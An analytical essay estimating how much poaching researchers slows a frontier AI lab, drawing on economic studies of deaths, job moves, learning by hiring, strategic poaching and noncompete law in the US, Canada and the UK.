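Unlike a researcher who dies, one who resigns can still be contacted and can usually explain unfinished work before leaving. Poege and colleagues doubt that a job move causes a loss comparable to a death, citing research that found substantial exchange of knowledge between former collaborators in different firms. The difference may be small between rival AI labs, where a company can cut off a departing employee's access on the day they resign and lawyers on both sides monitor what the person says.

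In other ways, a resignation is worse for the source lab than a death. The rival chooses whom to approach and will prefer the people whose loss would hurt the lab most, whereas a death can happen to anyone on the staff. The rival may also hire several people who work together, and those who leave can recruit more of their former colleagues. In Germany, a colleague's death made people more likely to stay, at least for a few months, but hearing good news from a friend about a new job probably makes them more likely to leave.

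A death also gives nothing to a competitor. In terms of the Alder and Birch example, these studies can help estimate the source lab's loss, *L*, but they contain no information about *G* or *S*.

### A rough estimate for an AI lab

None of the studies covers an organisation that spends more on computers than on people, so turning their results into a delay for an AI lab takes a model. A simple one is

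speed = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where *L* is now effective research labour, which counts a very productive researcher as several ordinary ones, and *C* is the compute available for research. Both start at 1, so speed starts at 1 too. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much labour matters. With *a* at 0.4, a 1% fall in *L* slows research by about 0.4%. Economists have long used this form, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) applied it to scientists and computing.

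Suppose ten researchers leave at once. Every input below is an assumption, including those with some evidence behind them.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of *L* that the ten leavers supplied | 8% | Invented. In a lab of 1,000 researchers, each leaver would be worth nearly nine of the others |
| Share of *L* that their close colleagues supply | 20% | Invented |
| Fall in those colleagues' output | 8% | Top of the range that Azoulay and colleagues found |
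| Weight of labour, *a* | 0.4 | Labour's share of research spending, rounded up |
| Time until the lab has replaced the ten | Nine months | Invented |
| Research compute, *C* | Unchanged | Simplification |

The departures reduce *L* from 1 to 0.92. The leavers' colleagues, who contribute 0.20, lose 8% of their output, which removes another 0.016 and brings *L* to 0.904. Raising 0.904 to the power 0.4 gives 0.96, so research runs 4% slower. Over nine months, the lab falls about 11 days behind where it would have been.

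The value of *a* comes from how a lab splits its research budget. If the lab splits it sensibly, the last dollar spent on researchers buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on chips. In this formula, that happens when labour's share of the budget equals *a*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also weight each research input by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

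Company accounts that the research group Epoch AI collected show similar staff shares. Staff accounted for about 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. At Anthropic in 2025 the share was at most 41%, because the $2.9 billion counted as staff spending also covers other costs. The staff share of 0.4 in the table is therefore high, which favors the view that poaching works.

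Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Days lost in the period |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| *a* is 0.2 | 5 |
| *a* is 0.25, about MiniMax's share | 7 |
| *a* is 0.8 | 21 |
| Colleagues lose nothing, as at the German workplaces | 9 |
| Colleagues lose 15%, as American co-inventors did after eight years | 12 |
| The ten leavers supplied 16% of *L* | 20 |
| Replacing them takes 18 months | 22 |
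| The lab loses half of all its research labour | 66 |

Economists have the best data on how much output the remaining colleagues lose, but this loss adds only about two days to the estimated delay. Even that is probably too much, because the estimate applies the loss from the first day, while in all the studies it took years to build up. The leavers' own share of the work and the time needed to replace them matter far more, and nobody outside a lab knows either. Still, it is hard to get an estimate above about three weeks for a raid of ten people. By comparison, Meta trailed the leaders by about four and a half months in 2026.

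A lab could also make up for the ten departures by buying about 7% more research compute, assuming *a* is 0.4. For a lab with Anthropic's 2025 research compute bill of $4.1 billion, that would cost roughly $215 million over nine months, or about $21 million per person lost. Retention offers of that size may therefore be ordinary business decisions, even when the expected delay is only 11 days.

The lab would have to take the extra chips from other uses, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an AI race in which a lab divides its compute among customers, research and safety work, with 50% going to research and 5% to safety at the start. Raising research compute by 7% would take 3.5 percentage points from the other two. A lab would presumably take them from customers. If it took them all from safety, it would cut safety compute by 70% to recover 11 days.

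Growth in compute can hide the loss. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A lab whose research compute grew at that rate would gain the extra 7% in about three weeks. It would then be working as fast as before the raid, so anyone comparing its pace before and after would see no dip. But it would still be behind where it would have been without the raid, because the new chips were coming anyway.

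### Can compute stand in for researchers?

The formula gives implausible results when the losses are large, because it lets compute replace people too easily. Under it, a lab that lost nine-tenths of its research labour would still run at 40% of its old speed, though there might be nobody left who could start a training run.

Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution. A value of 1 gives the formula above. If the value is well above 1, a lab can easily swap one input for the other. If it is 0, the lab cannot swap them at all, just as a taxi firm that loses a driver gains nothing by buying another car. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of AI companies. When they treated raw compute as the other input, the estimate was 2.58, which means compute was a good substitute for researchers.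 When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error.

The contradiction comes from two ways of measuring the price of compute. Wages took up a shrinking share of spending as researchers became more expensive relative to a unit of compute. By that measure, companies were shifting their spending away from the input that had become more expensive, as they would if researchers and compute were substitutes. But the largest models kept growing, so the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose even faster than the cost of researchers. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input whose price was rising fastest, which suggests they could not do without it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

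This dispute matters less than it seems to for a raid on ten people. With an elasticity of 2.58, the delay is still about 11 days. With an elasticity of zero, it is 26 days if the lab had idle chips and too few researchers, but there is no delay if the lab was short of chips and had a long queue of untested ideas. For a lab that loses half its research labour, the same three cases give delays of about 59 days, 137 days and zero.

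### When only one person can do the job

All these estimates assume that a lab can share out any departing researcher's work among the others. Suppose instead that one engineer is the only person at a lab who understands the software that restarts a training run after a hardware failure. If she supplies 1% of *L*, then by the formula, losing her for nine months delays the lab by about one day. But if the lab's next large run cannot start without her, it has to wait until the lab has found and trained a replacement. If that takes four months and the run is due in one, the lab loses three months.

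How long a researcher's departure delays a lab has little to do with talent. Losing a brilliant researcher whose deputy knows just as much would delay the lab by a few days, while losing a competent engineer who never wrote anything down could delay it by months. The average delay in any study can also hide a few very long ones. If a raid on ten people has a one in five chance of taking somebody whose absence would stop work for 90 days, the expected delay rises from 11 days to 29, and most of it comes from that unlikely case.

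None of the economists studied people like this separately. The German results come closest and are mildly reassuring, since established companies usually knew whom to promote and had somebody at the same site who could take over. The results for startups are less reassuring, because startups had not made up for the loss of an early employee even after ten years. A frontier lab is large enough to resemble the German companies in most of its work, but its small group of pre-training leaders may be closer to a startup.

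Managers can do a good deal to limit the output lost when a key researcher leaves. They can rotate people through critical jobs or pay two engineers to learn the same system, which slows work somewhat every month but helps avoid a rare, long stoppage. Rivals' offers make these precautions more valuable, so poaching may slow a lab slightly even in a year when nobody leaves.

### When AI does more of the research

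AI systems now do part of the work that *L* measures. If AI supplies half of a lab's effective research labour and departures affect only the human half, the work lost from the ten leavers and their colleagues falls from 9.6% of *L* to 4.8%, and the delay falls from 11 days to about five. But if each researcher directs a group of AI agents, a departure also leaves those agents idle until a colleague who understands the project takes them over. In that case, automation has not reduced the researcher's share of *L*, and it makes the handover more important.

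*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a long list of tasks. AI can do some of them and only humans can do the rest, though the human-only share shrinks as AI improves. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. As AI needs less compute for its tasks, the lab's pace depends more and more on the few that still need people.

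Suppose, as an extreme case, that choosing which experiments to run is the only task humans still do, and that it sets the pace for everything else. If the ten researchers who left did 30% of the choosing and nobody could cover for them, research would slow by 30%, and the lab would lose about 82 days of progress over nine months. Their departure would matter more than before, even though the lab would need far fewer people overall.

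How close labs are to that point depends on how well AI chooses experiments, an ability that researchers call taste and the skill labs pay most for. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on taste and expresses the result as a compute multiplier, because better choices achieve the same progress with less computing. The test runs on a single AI chip and gives quick, clear scores. Frontier labs run much larger experiments, many of them at once, so projecting from the test to a frontier lab requires the large assumption that taste improves at the same rate in both settings.

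Evidence on AI's overall contribution is better, though still indirect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They calculate that if the gain reached about 15% a point, AI progress would begin to speed itself up even with no growth in staff or compute. The 9% has been rising, and it may leave out improvements in taste, since *TasteVal* notes that an estimate of that size does not count them.

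The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called the evidence mixed. It said that benchmarks don't capture the ambiguous goals researchers work with or the long wait to learn whether a change improved a model. Models have improved a good deal since then, but neither problem is mainly a lack of coding skill. Both call for the kind of judgement a training lead brings to a run, and a lab that lost its training lead would be the first to run into them.

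Forecasters at the AI Futures Project define a milestone called "Automated Coder", which AI reaches when the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Past that point, poaching a rival's ordinary programmers would hardly slow it, though poaching the people who decide what to build still might.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts its race at that milestone, and its formula for the pace of progress no longer includes human researchers. The pace depends on how capable the models already are and on the square root of research compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. In this model, a competitor could not slow such a lab by hiring its staff, but might do so by outbidding it for chips.

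## What happens to both firms when staff move to a rival

Because a poached researcher goes on working for another firm, studies of job moves can measure what the new employer gains and how much knowledge flows back to the old one, which studies of researchers' deaths cannot. But people choose when to move, so a firm's results after a departure partly reflect what was already happening there. Economists try to correct for this by comparing firms or inventors that looked alike beforehand, which helps but doesn't remove the problem.

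### Who leaves, and for where

In *Who Leaves, Where To, and Why Worry?* (2012), Campbell, Ganco, Franco and Agarwal studied legal services using US census records that link employees to their employers. The highest earners were less likely to leave than their lower-paid colleagues, but those who left were more likely to help start a new firm than to join an established one. Departures to new firms harmed the old employer more than departures to established firms, even after adjusting for the quality of the employees who left.

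The first finding gives some independent support to Altman's claim that OpenAI's best people stayed, because Campbell and colleagues ranked people by their pay before anybody left. But a lawyer's pay tracks the business they bring in, and Meta's 2025 offers went to a few named researchers at sums no law firm has to match.

The second finding probably applies less well to AI, because a group that leaves a frontier lab cannot take the supercomputers, and few of the lab's customers will follow it. A law firm consists largely of lawyers and their clients, and a departing group can take both. The recruitment part of the finding does carry over, since founders have a strong reason to bring former colleagues along, as Murati did.

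Damon Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed Silicon Valley law firms over fifty years and found that a firm became more likely to fail after one of its lawyers left to found another. Wezel, Cattani and Pennings (2006), in *Competitive Implications of Interfirm Mobility*, found something similar among Dutch accounting firms between 1880 and 1986. The risk of failure was greater when several people left together, founded their own firm, or set up nearby.

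Lawyers and accountants also leave firms that are already failing, so some of these firms were probably failing before anyone left. Most were small enough that a few partners made up a large share of the business. The results are more relevant to an AI startup than to a lab with thousands of employees.

It also matters whether the new employer is a competitor. *Gone but not lost* (2008) examined patent attorneys who moved between law firms and Fortune 500 companies. It argued that a law firm can benefit when an attorney joins a client, because the attorney may send work back, and that losing one to a competitor should hurt more. By taking a stake in Dean's new company, Google is trying to make a departure to a competitor more like a departure to a client.

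### When a rival hires someone who knows the methods

Professional sport offers a rare chance to see an organisation that has lost staff compete directly with its rivals, and to measure the results. From 1979 to 2002 the San Francisco 49ers were among the best teams in American football, partly because of a style of attack that their coach, Bill Walsh, had developed. Assistants who had learned it from him took jobs at other teams. *The Routine May Be Stable but the Advantage Is Not* (Aime, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) analysed 412 of the 49ers' games over those 23 seasons.

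The 49ers won 66% of the games, by an average of 6.4 points. Their margin was more than five points lower when the opposing team had a coach who had worked directly under Walsh. Aime and colleagues think that such a coach helps a team either copy the method or prepare a defence against it. Teams also learned without hiring anybody. For every three games the opposing coach had played against someone experienced in Walsh's system, the 49ers' margin fell by about a point.

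In the Alder and Birch example's terms, the five points are mostly *G*, the hiring side's gain, because the 49ers were the same team whoever they faced that season. The extra points that opponents earned through practice count toward *S*, the know-how that spreads to everyone. Some of the difference may have another cause, since Walsh's former assistants spread through the league over time and the 49ers were a losing team by 1999.

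A defence that works against the 49ers is useless for anything else, so their opponents could gain on them without the sport getting any better. In AI, most of what a researcher brings from another lab helps the new lab build better models.

### How a firm learns by hiring

Learning by hiring happens in stages, and a firm can stop at any stage. For example, a researcher might join a lab after three years of preparing training data for a competitor.

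1. She arrives knowing which mixtures of data worked, which failed, and roughly how large a test has to be before its result can be trusted.
2. She uses this in her own work and skips experiments that her new colleagues would have run.
3. Colleagues question her, watch her work and start to make the same choices.
4. The team builds those choices into its software and routines, so the lab keeps them even if she leaves.

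The first two stages need only a good recruit, but the third needs colleagues who listen, and the fourth needs managers willing to change how the lab works.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) counted how often a firm's new patents cited patents that a recruit had filed before arriving. It compared this with citations to similar patents by other inventors. Hiring the recruit increased the firm's use of their earlier inventions by about 219%, so a firm that would otherwise have cited them ten times cited them about 32 times. But the recruits themselves accounted for almost half of the increase, and their share stayed high for years. Much of the knowledge stayed with the recruits instead of spreading to their new colleagues.

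A hiring lab may do better because its researchers work on one shared model, and a useful trick goes into code that everyone runs. The measure also misses knowledge of what failed, which is probably the most valuable thing a recruit can bring to a frontier lab. Firms don't patent failed experiments, so that knowledge leaves no citations.

How much a firm learns from a recruit also depends on what it already knows. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found in *Learning-by-Hiring* that engineers transferred more knowledge when their expertise was far from the new employer's and when they worked outside its core technology. A lab that is weak at pre-training should therefore gain more from hiring a rival's pre-training lead than a lab that is already strong, although it may also be less able to use what the recruit knows.

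### What comes back to the old employer

The most encouraging evidence for a firm that has lost people comes from Denmark. *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* (Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde, 2011) covers every Danish firm that did research and development between 1999 and 2004. As learning by hiring predicts, firms that hired more workers were more innovative, especially if the recruits came from innovative firms.

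When a worker left for an innovative firm, the old employer's innovative activity also rose. Kaiser and colleagues presume that the leavers stayed in touch with former coworkers, and they found that the knowledge flowing back more than made up for the disruption and the lost knowledge. They also associated job moves with more total innovation across the two employers.

If the same held for AI labs, *L* would be negative, and hiring a competitor's researchers would speed up the competitor's program. There are good reasons to doubt this. Firms in a growing field hire from one another while they all patent more, which could produce the same pattern even if no knowledge flowed back. The study also covered a whole economy, so many of the moves were between firms that did not compete.

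Sharoni (2023), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, combined patent records with online professional profiles for about 300,000 inventors in the United States and identified 49,902 who had moved to another region between 1990 and 2022. She compared the co-inventors they left behind with the co-inventors of similar people who had not moved. Those left behind filed about 9% more patents a year, and citations to their patents rose by almost 15%. The gains took about three years to appear.

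By contrast, Jaravel and colleagues, whose matching method Sharoni adapted, found that inventors filed about 9% fewer patents after a co-inventor died. If both estimates are right, the 18-point difference between them is roughly the benefit of having a former partner alive and working elsewhere. That is probably an overestimate, because moves, unlike deaths, are not random. Inventors often move after a success, and the colleagues who shared in it may get more money and better conditions. Sharoni checked for this and found that the size of the effect varied in ways that a shared success would not explain.

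She also found that the gain came from new contacts in the region the partner moved to. Before the move, 4.4% of the inventors left behind had a collaborator in that region. Afterwards, 19.6% did, and 11.3% had one there other than the partner who had moved. They also cited more patents from that region. Inventors who had no earlier collaborators there filed 10% more patents, and their citations rose by 21%. For inventors who already had collaborators there, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

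Some of the movers Sharoni studied only transferred to another office of the same company, where nobody had any reason to keep secrets. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) examines moves between separate firms. Semiconductor companies that lost an engineer became more likely to cite the patents of the company that hired them, and the effect was stronger when the two companies were far apart. Nearby firms presumably had other ways to keep up with each other.

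### Would it survive secrecy between AI labs?

In Sharoni's model of how inventors learn, an inventor's information is their own knowledge plus a share of everyone else's. For a direct collaborator, the share is the fraction of the collaborator's time spent with the inventor. For a collaborator's collaborator, it is the product of the fractions for the two links.

In an invented example, everyone has one unit of knowledge and Dana spends half her time working with Sam, so he gets 0.5 units from her. Dana then joins another lab, where eight new colleagues each spend a quarter of their time with her. If she still spends a fraction *c* of her time with Sam, he gets *c* units from her and 8 × 0.25 × *c* = 2*c* units from her colleagues through her, for a total of 3*c*.

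| Dana's time still spent with Sam | What Sam learns through her |
|---|---|
| Before the move, 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 17% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.15 |
| None | 0 |

Sam is better informed than before as long as Dana gives him more than about a sixth of her time. Old colleagues at two universities could easily do that, but researchers at competing labs cannot, and an occasional dinner takes perhaps 1% of her time. Even if Dana gives him 20%, Sam has lost most of the work they used to do together, and the table does not include that loss.

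The model may underestimate how much knowledge passes at dinners, because it assumes that the amount is proportional to time. Dana can mention in a few seconds that a promising method stopped working on large models, and that remark could save Sam's lab weeks of experiments. Secrecy rules would have to prevent nearly all such remarks to stop most of the flow of knowledge.

Two other features of frontier AI point towards a small effect. In all these studies, the old employer could read the new employer's patents, whereas frontier labs leave many of their best methods unpublished. Most of the leading American labs also have large offices around San Francisco, where researchers at one lab already know people at the others. In Sharoni's data, the inventors who gained nothing measurable were those with existing contacts.

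A lab that loses a researcher to a nearby lab should probably expect to get a little useful information back, but not enough to make up for the loss. It could get more back when a researcher leaves for a distant place where it knows nobody, provided that the person is free to talk.

### Do stars take their performance with them?

The hiring lab's gain depends on whether a researcher is as productive after the move as before. Stock analysts are a good test of this because magazines rank them every year and they often change banks. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studied star analysts over nine years and found that moving helped neither their performance nor the market value of the companies that hired them.

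On average, the performance of star analysts who changed banks fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or went to a weaker bank. Analysts who moved with teammates, or to a bank with better resources, showed no significant decline. Groysberg and colleagues conclude that part of an analyst's apparent talent comes from the firm and the people around them.

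Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral, Hegde and Peeters (2021) appear to contradict this in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* They used 37 years of American patents to follow inventors across employers and separate each inventor's contribution from the firm's. Inventors' skill was five to ten times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining differences in inventors' output.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different things. If 100 inventors had yearly outputs ranging from 1 to 100, and any of them would lose 20% by changing firms, skill would explain nearly all the differences in their output because the range is so wide. But the best inventor's output would still drop from 100 to 80 after a move, and the hiring firm would be paying for an output of 100.

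If a star researcher produces 100 units at one lab but only 80 after moving to another, the field as a whole loses 20 units, not counting any benefit from the knowledge that spreads. The loss should be smallest when a team moves together to a lab with more compute, which is also the kind of move that worries source labs most and helps the hiring lab most.

The analysts' fall in the rankings is only a rough guide to AI, because their rankings depended on the opinion of clients, whom a bank's sales staff helped to keep happy, while a researcher's code can be tested by whether it trains a better model. But researchers do depend on their lab's internal tools and need some months to learn new ones.

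### Do companies poach in order to harm?

All the evidence so far concerns what happens when people move, not whether companies recruit in order to hurt a competitor. Most executives would not admit to doing so, but *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition* (Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues, 2025) examines the question indirectly.

Many large American companies base part of their chief executive's pay on how the company performs against a published list of other companies. In a typical plan, the executive gets 25% of a target award if the company beats a quarter of the list, 100% if it beats half and 200% if it beats three quarters. The median target award was $2.6 million, so finishing in the top quarter instead of the bottom was worth $5.2 million. An executive with such a plan gains as much when a listed company does badly as when their own does well, if their company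 moves up the same number of places either way.

A firm could use poaching to weaken a competitor even if it loses money on the hire. Suppose an engineer costs her employer $2 million a year and brings in $5 million. A rival hires her for $3 million a year, though she would bring in only $2.5 million there. The rival loses $0.5 million a year and her old employer loses $3 million, so the rival gains $2.5 million a year relative to her old employer. This fails if the old employer can quickly replace her with someone as good, so Bloomfield and colleagues expected to see it mainly with staff who are hard to replace.

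One study used résumés to track moves between 1,113 large companies and their closest competitors, 4,359 in all, from 2009 to 2019. Each of its 199,377 observations covered one company, one competitor and one year. A company counted as having poached if it hired at least one person who had left the competitor within about the previous six months, which happened in 15.7% of observations.

Poaching happened in 41.3% of cases when the competitor was on the list the board set for its executive, and in 14.9% when it wasn't. Most of that gap arises because boards tend to list large companies in the same business, which would trade staff anyway. Comparing the same pair of companies in years when the competitor was on the list and years when it wasn't shows that being listed raised the chance of poaching by 3.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the average rate.

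Several further comparisons fit the idea of deliberate harm:

| Type of hire or pay plan | Rise in the chance of poaching, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff | 2.2 |
| Less skilled staff | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| Staff with more than two years at the competitor | 2.3 |
| Staff with two years or less | 1.0, not distinguishable from zero |
| Plan compares share prices only | 2.7 |
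| Plan also compares profits or operating results | 7.4 |
| Comparison makes up a large part of the executive's goals | 4.2 |
| Comparison makes up a small part | 2.0 |

The contrast between long-serving and newer staff is weak, because the two estimates are within each other's margin of error. The contrast between types of plan is more convincing. Losing skilled people affects a company's operating results sooner than its share price, so an executive whose pay depends on those results has more to gain from poaching.

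Bloomfield and colleagues then tested other explanations for the result. If two companies had simply become more alike, staff should have moved more in both directions, but the listed companies did not hire any more from the companies that had listed them. Nor did the pairs' products or share prices become more similar. If executives had simply become more aware of certain companies, they should also have poached from the companies that their boards used as a guide to setting pay levels, which executives gain nothing by outperforming, but they didn't. The rise in poaching began in the year a company joined the list, with no sign of it in the two years before.

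This is good evidence that pay plans change whom companies recruit, but weaker evidence that the companies mean to do harm. An executive who needs to beat particular companies also has a reason to learn how they work, and the best way to do that is to hire their experienced staff. The football coaches show how much that can help in a direct contest. Either motive would lead to more hiring of skilled people from listed competitors, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that intent is hard to establish.

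### Did the targets do worse?

Bloomfield and colleagues found that when a company went from appearing on the median number of other companies' lists to the 75th percentile, its pay bill rose by 2.7% relative to sales and 3.1% per employee. The increase was concentrated among companies that had lost staff to the companies listing them. The economists call this evidence descriptive, partly because few companies publish their pay bills. They could not measure whether poaching harmed the results of the companies on the lists, because too many other things affect a company's performance.

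The 3.1% pay increase looks too large for poaching alone to explain. In an earlier draft, the team estimated that a company with such a pay plan made about five extra hires a year in total from the companies on its list, typically 17 of them. That is about one extra departure every three years for each listed company. A company with 10,000 employees would be unlikely to raise everyone's pay that much in response, even if several competitors listed it. Another possible explanation is that growing companies both pay more and appear on more lists.

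Failed approaches could account for some of the effect. Résumés record only the people who left, but an employer may also have to raise the pay of someone who turns down a rival's offer. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this serves the competitor's purpose too. OpenAI's counteroffers in the summer of 2025 were a much more expensive example.

If the 3.1% figure is right and applies to AI labs, the extra pay would come to about $90 million a year for Anthropic, whose staff costs in 2025 were at most $2.9 billion. If the lab took all of this from its $4.1 billion research compute budget, research compute would fall by 2.2%. Under the formula for research speed, with labour's weight at 0.4, research would slow by about 1.3%, or five days over the year. A campaign of large offers to senior researchers could cost much more.

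Poaching also costs the hiring firm money, and in AI that firm would not get the whole benefit of slowing a rival. If OpenAI slowed down, Meta, Google and Anthropic would all gain on it, but only the one that made the offers would have paid. Similarly, executives ranked against a list of 17 companies gain at most one place by harming one of them, which may be why poaching was somewhat more common between companies with similar recent profits. A frontier lab that hires a rival's researchers at these prices therefore needs the researchers' own work to be worth most of the money.

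## What noncompete and trade secret law shows

The main weakness of studies of job moves is that people choose when to leave. Changes in noncompete law offer a way around this. When a state starts or stops enforcing noncompetes, leaving becomes harder or easier for everyone at once, while the people and their projects stay the same. Economists call such a change a natural experiment because it comes from outside the firms and alters only one condition.

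Studies of noncompete and trade secret law usually compare a state whose law changed with similar states whose law did not. Suppose that 10% of one state's inventors changed employers each year before a new law and 9% afterwards, while in the other states the share rose from 10% to 10.5%. The estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 points, because mobility would probably have risen in the first state too without the new law. The estimate is wrong if something else affected mobility in that state at the same time, or if legislators changed the law because of how local firms were doing.

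### Michigan's mistake and Hawaii's ban

Michigan is a good case because its legislators seem to have changed the law by accident. The state had refused to enforce noncompetes since 1905, but when it rewrote its antitrust law in 1985, it repealed the old ban. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to see when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. After allowing for changes in the car industry, it found that Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states.

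The fall was sharper among inventors with firm-specific skills and among those who specialised in a narrow technical field. A specialist, such as someone who leads pre-training runs, has few possible employers, and most of them compete with the current one, so a noncompete rules out nearly every suitable job.

Enforcement also pushed inventors out of Michigan into states that did not enforce noncompetes. The effect was strongest among inventors who had more collaborators and whose work was more influential.

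Hawaii deliberately went the other way in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for employees of technology businesses only. A local chamber of commerce objected that the agreements help some technology companies compete globally (Fortune, 2015). Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found in *Locked In?* that the ban raised job mobility by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%.

Hawaii also banned clauses that stop people from recruiting their former co-workers, according to Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023). Team moves usually depend on such recruiting, so part of the 11% rise may have come from this ban. Hawaii's technology sector is also small.

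The economists therefore also compared states across the country. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement of noncompetes, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started in states that didn't enforce them. An earlier draft of *Locked In?*, covering thirty states, found that technology workers in stricter states were also more likely to leave the state, as in Michigan.

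These effects are modest. If 100 researchers would leave a lab in a year without noncompetes, Michigan's result implies that about 92 would leave with noncompetes in place. These estimates may miss part of the effect, because workers often honour contracts that no court would enforce, and a ban does little for people who don't know about it.

### Do firms invent more when people can leave?

If losing people only hurt firms, a state that made leaving harder should have ended up inventing more. Research summarised by ProMarket found that five years after a typical increase in enforcement, the share of inventors who changed employers was 31% lower, and 64% lower at venture-backed firms. Firms also cited their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, as one would expect if they were learning less by hiring.

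The 31% fall is nearly four times the one Marx and colleagues found in Michigan. The effect may grow over time as employers add the clause to new contracts, and the laws also differ.

In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) used every change in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014 to study the effect on total innovation. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement cut patenting by 16 to 19% over the following ten years. They checked whether firms were just patenting a smaller share of their inventions, and concluded that innovation itself had fallen.

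The main argument for enforcing noncompetes is that a firm invests more in its people when it expects to keep them. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* partly supports this, reporting that most studies associate stricter enforcement with more spending on training and equipment, but also with lower wages and mobility. Johnson and colleagues think the investment benefit exists but that the harm from reduced mobility and fewer new firms outweighs it.

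Gerald Carlino, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found a different result for Michigan in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (2017). New firms appeared at about the same rate after 1985 as they would have otherwise, and patents in mechanical technology, the state's most important field, increased. One state with one dominant industry is weak evidence against a study of many law changes, but it is a reason to doubt that the study's result holds for every kind of firm.

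A state's total counts both the employer that lost an inventor and the one that gained them, so a lower total under strict enforcement means that, in the terms of the Alder and Birch example, *G* and *S* together were larger than *L*. A firm that lost its best inventor in a state with free movement could still have been badly hurt while its neighbours prospered. The state total also includes startups, which matter less in frontier AI because few new companies can afford the compute.

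### Gilson's argument about California

California's refusal to enforce noncompetes dates from 1872, long before the state had an electronics industry, so nobody designed it to help one. Gilson could therefore treat the contrast with Massachusetts, where engineers had similar training and worked on similar products, as something like an experiment.

The best support for Gilson comes from *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), in which Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer compared how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Men in Silicon Valley moved more often than those in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as those in California's other computer clusters. This suggests that state law played some part, not only Silicon Valley's culture.

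But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The law covers every industry in the state, so it cannot have caused the job-hopping by itself.

However, the law professors Barnett and Sichelman (2020) argue in *The Case for Noncompetes* that the Boston firms fell behind for technological and economic reasons. Many of those firms made minicomputers, mid-sized machines that lost their market to personal computers. A company in that position would decline whether or not its engineers had signed noncompetes.

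Other regions do not fit Gilson's account neatly either. The Boston area became a world centre of biotechnology while Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, and Microsoft and Amazon grew in Washington State under similar rules. California's law was the same in 1975, when Route 128 was thriving. The law probably helped Silicon Valley adapt once the industry changed, but there is little reason to think it determined which region came out ahead. For AI, the weaker claim that the law helped is enough, because most of the leading American labs are already in California, where researchers can move freely between them.

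### The law in December 2026

In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule that would have barred most noncompetes nationwide. A federal court in Texas struck it down that August. The commission dropped its appeals on 5 September 2025 and agreed to let the ruling stand, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions*. State law therefore still determines whether a noncompete is enforceable.

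Husch Blackwell, a law firm, lists California, Oklahoma, North Dakota, Minnesota, Washington and Wyoming as states that ban most noncompetes. Other states enforce them with limits, or only against higher earners. Florida and Kansas have instead made enforcement easier by presuming that certain agreements are enforceable. Florida's 2025 law allows noncompetes of up to four years for highly paid staff, which would include AI researchers.

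The FTC still brings individual noncompete cases, but they have little to do with researchers. The day before it gave up on the rule, it filed one against Gateway Services, a pet cremation company. The FTC accused Gateway of barring more than 1,780 employees, including drivers, from working in the industry anywhere in the country for a year after they left.

Ontario outlawed most noncompetes in 2021, but an employer can still enforce one against an executive or against someone who sold a business and then worked for the buyer, as an employment lawyer explained in Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026). A founder hired in an acquihire could fall under either exception.

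London is the main place where a frontier lab holds its researchers to noncompetes. English courts enforce a noncompete only if it is no broader than necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential research. Google DeepMind's noncompetes reportedly last six to twelve months, on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their noncompetes.

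The British government may limit noncompete clauses. In 2023 a Conservative government proposed capping them at three months but never legislated. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper with several options, including a cap on length, a complete ban and a ban only for workers paid below a salary threshold. A three-month cap would remove at least half of the delay DeepMind now imposes, while a ban below a salary threshold would not affect its researchers.

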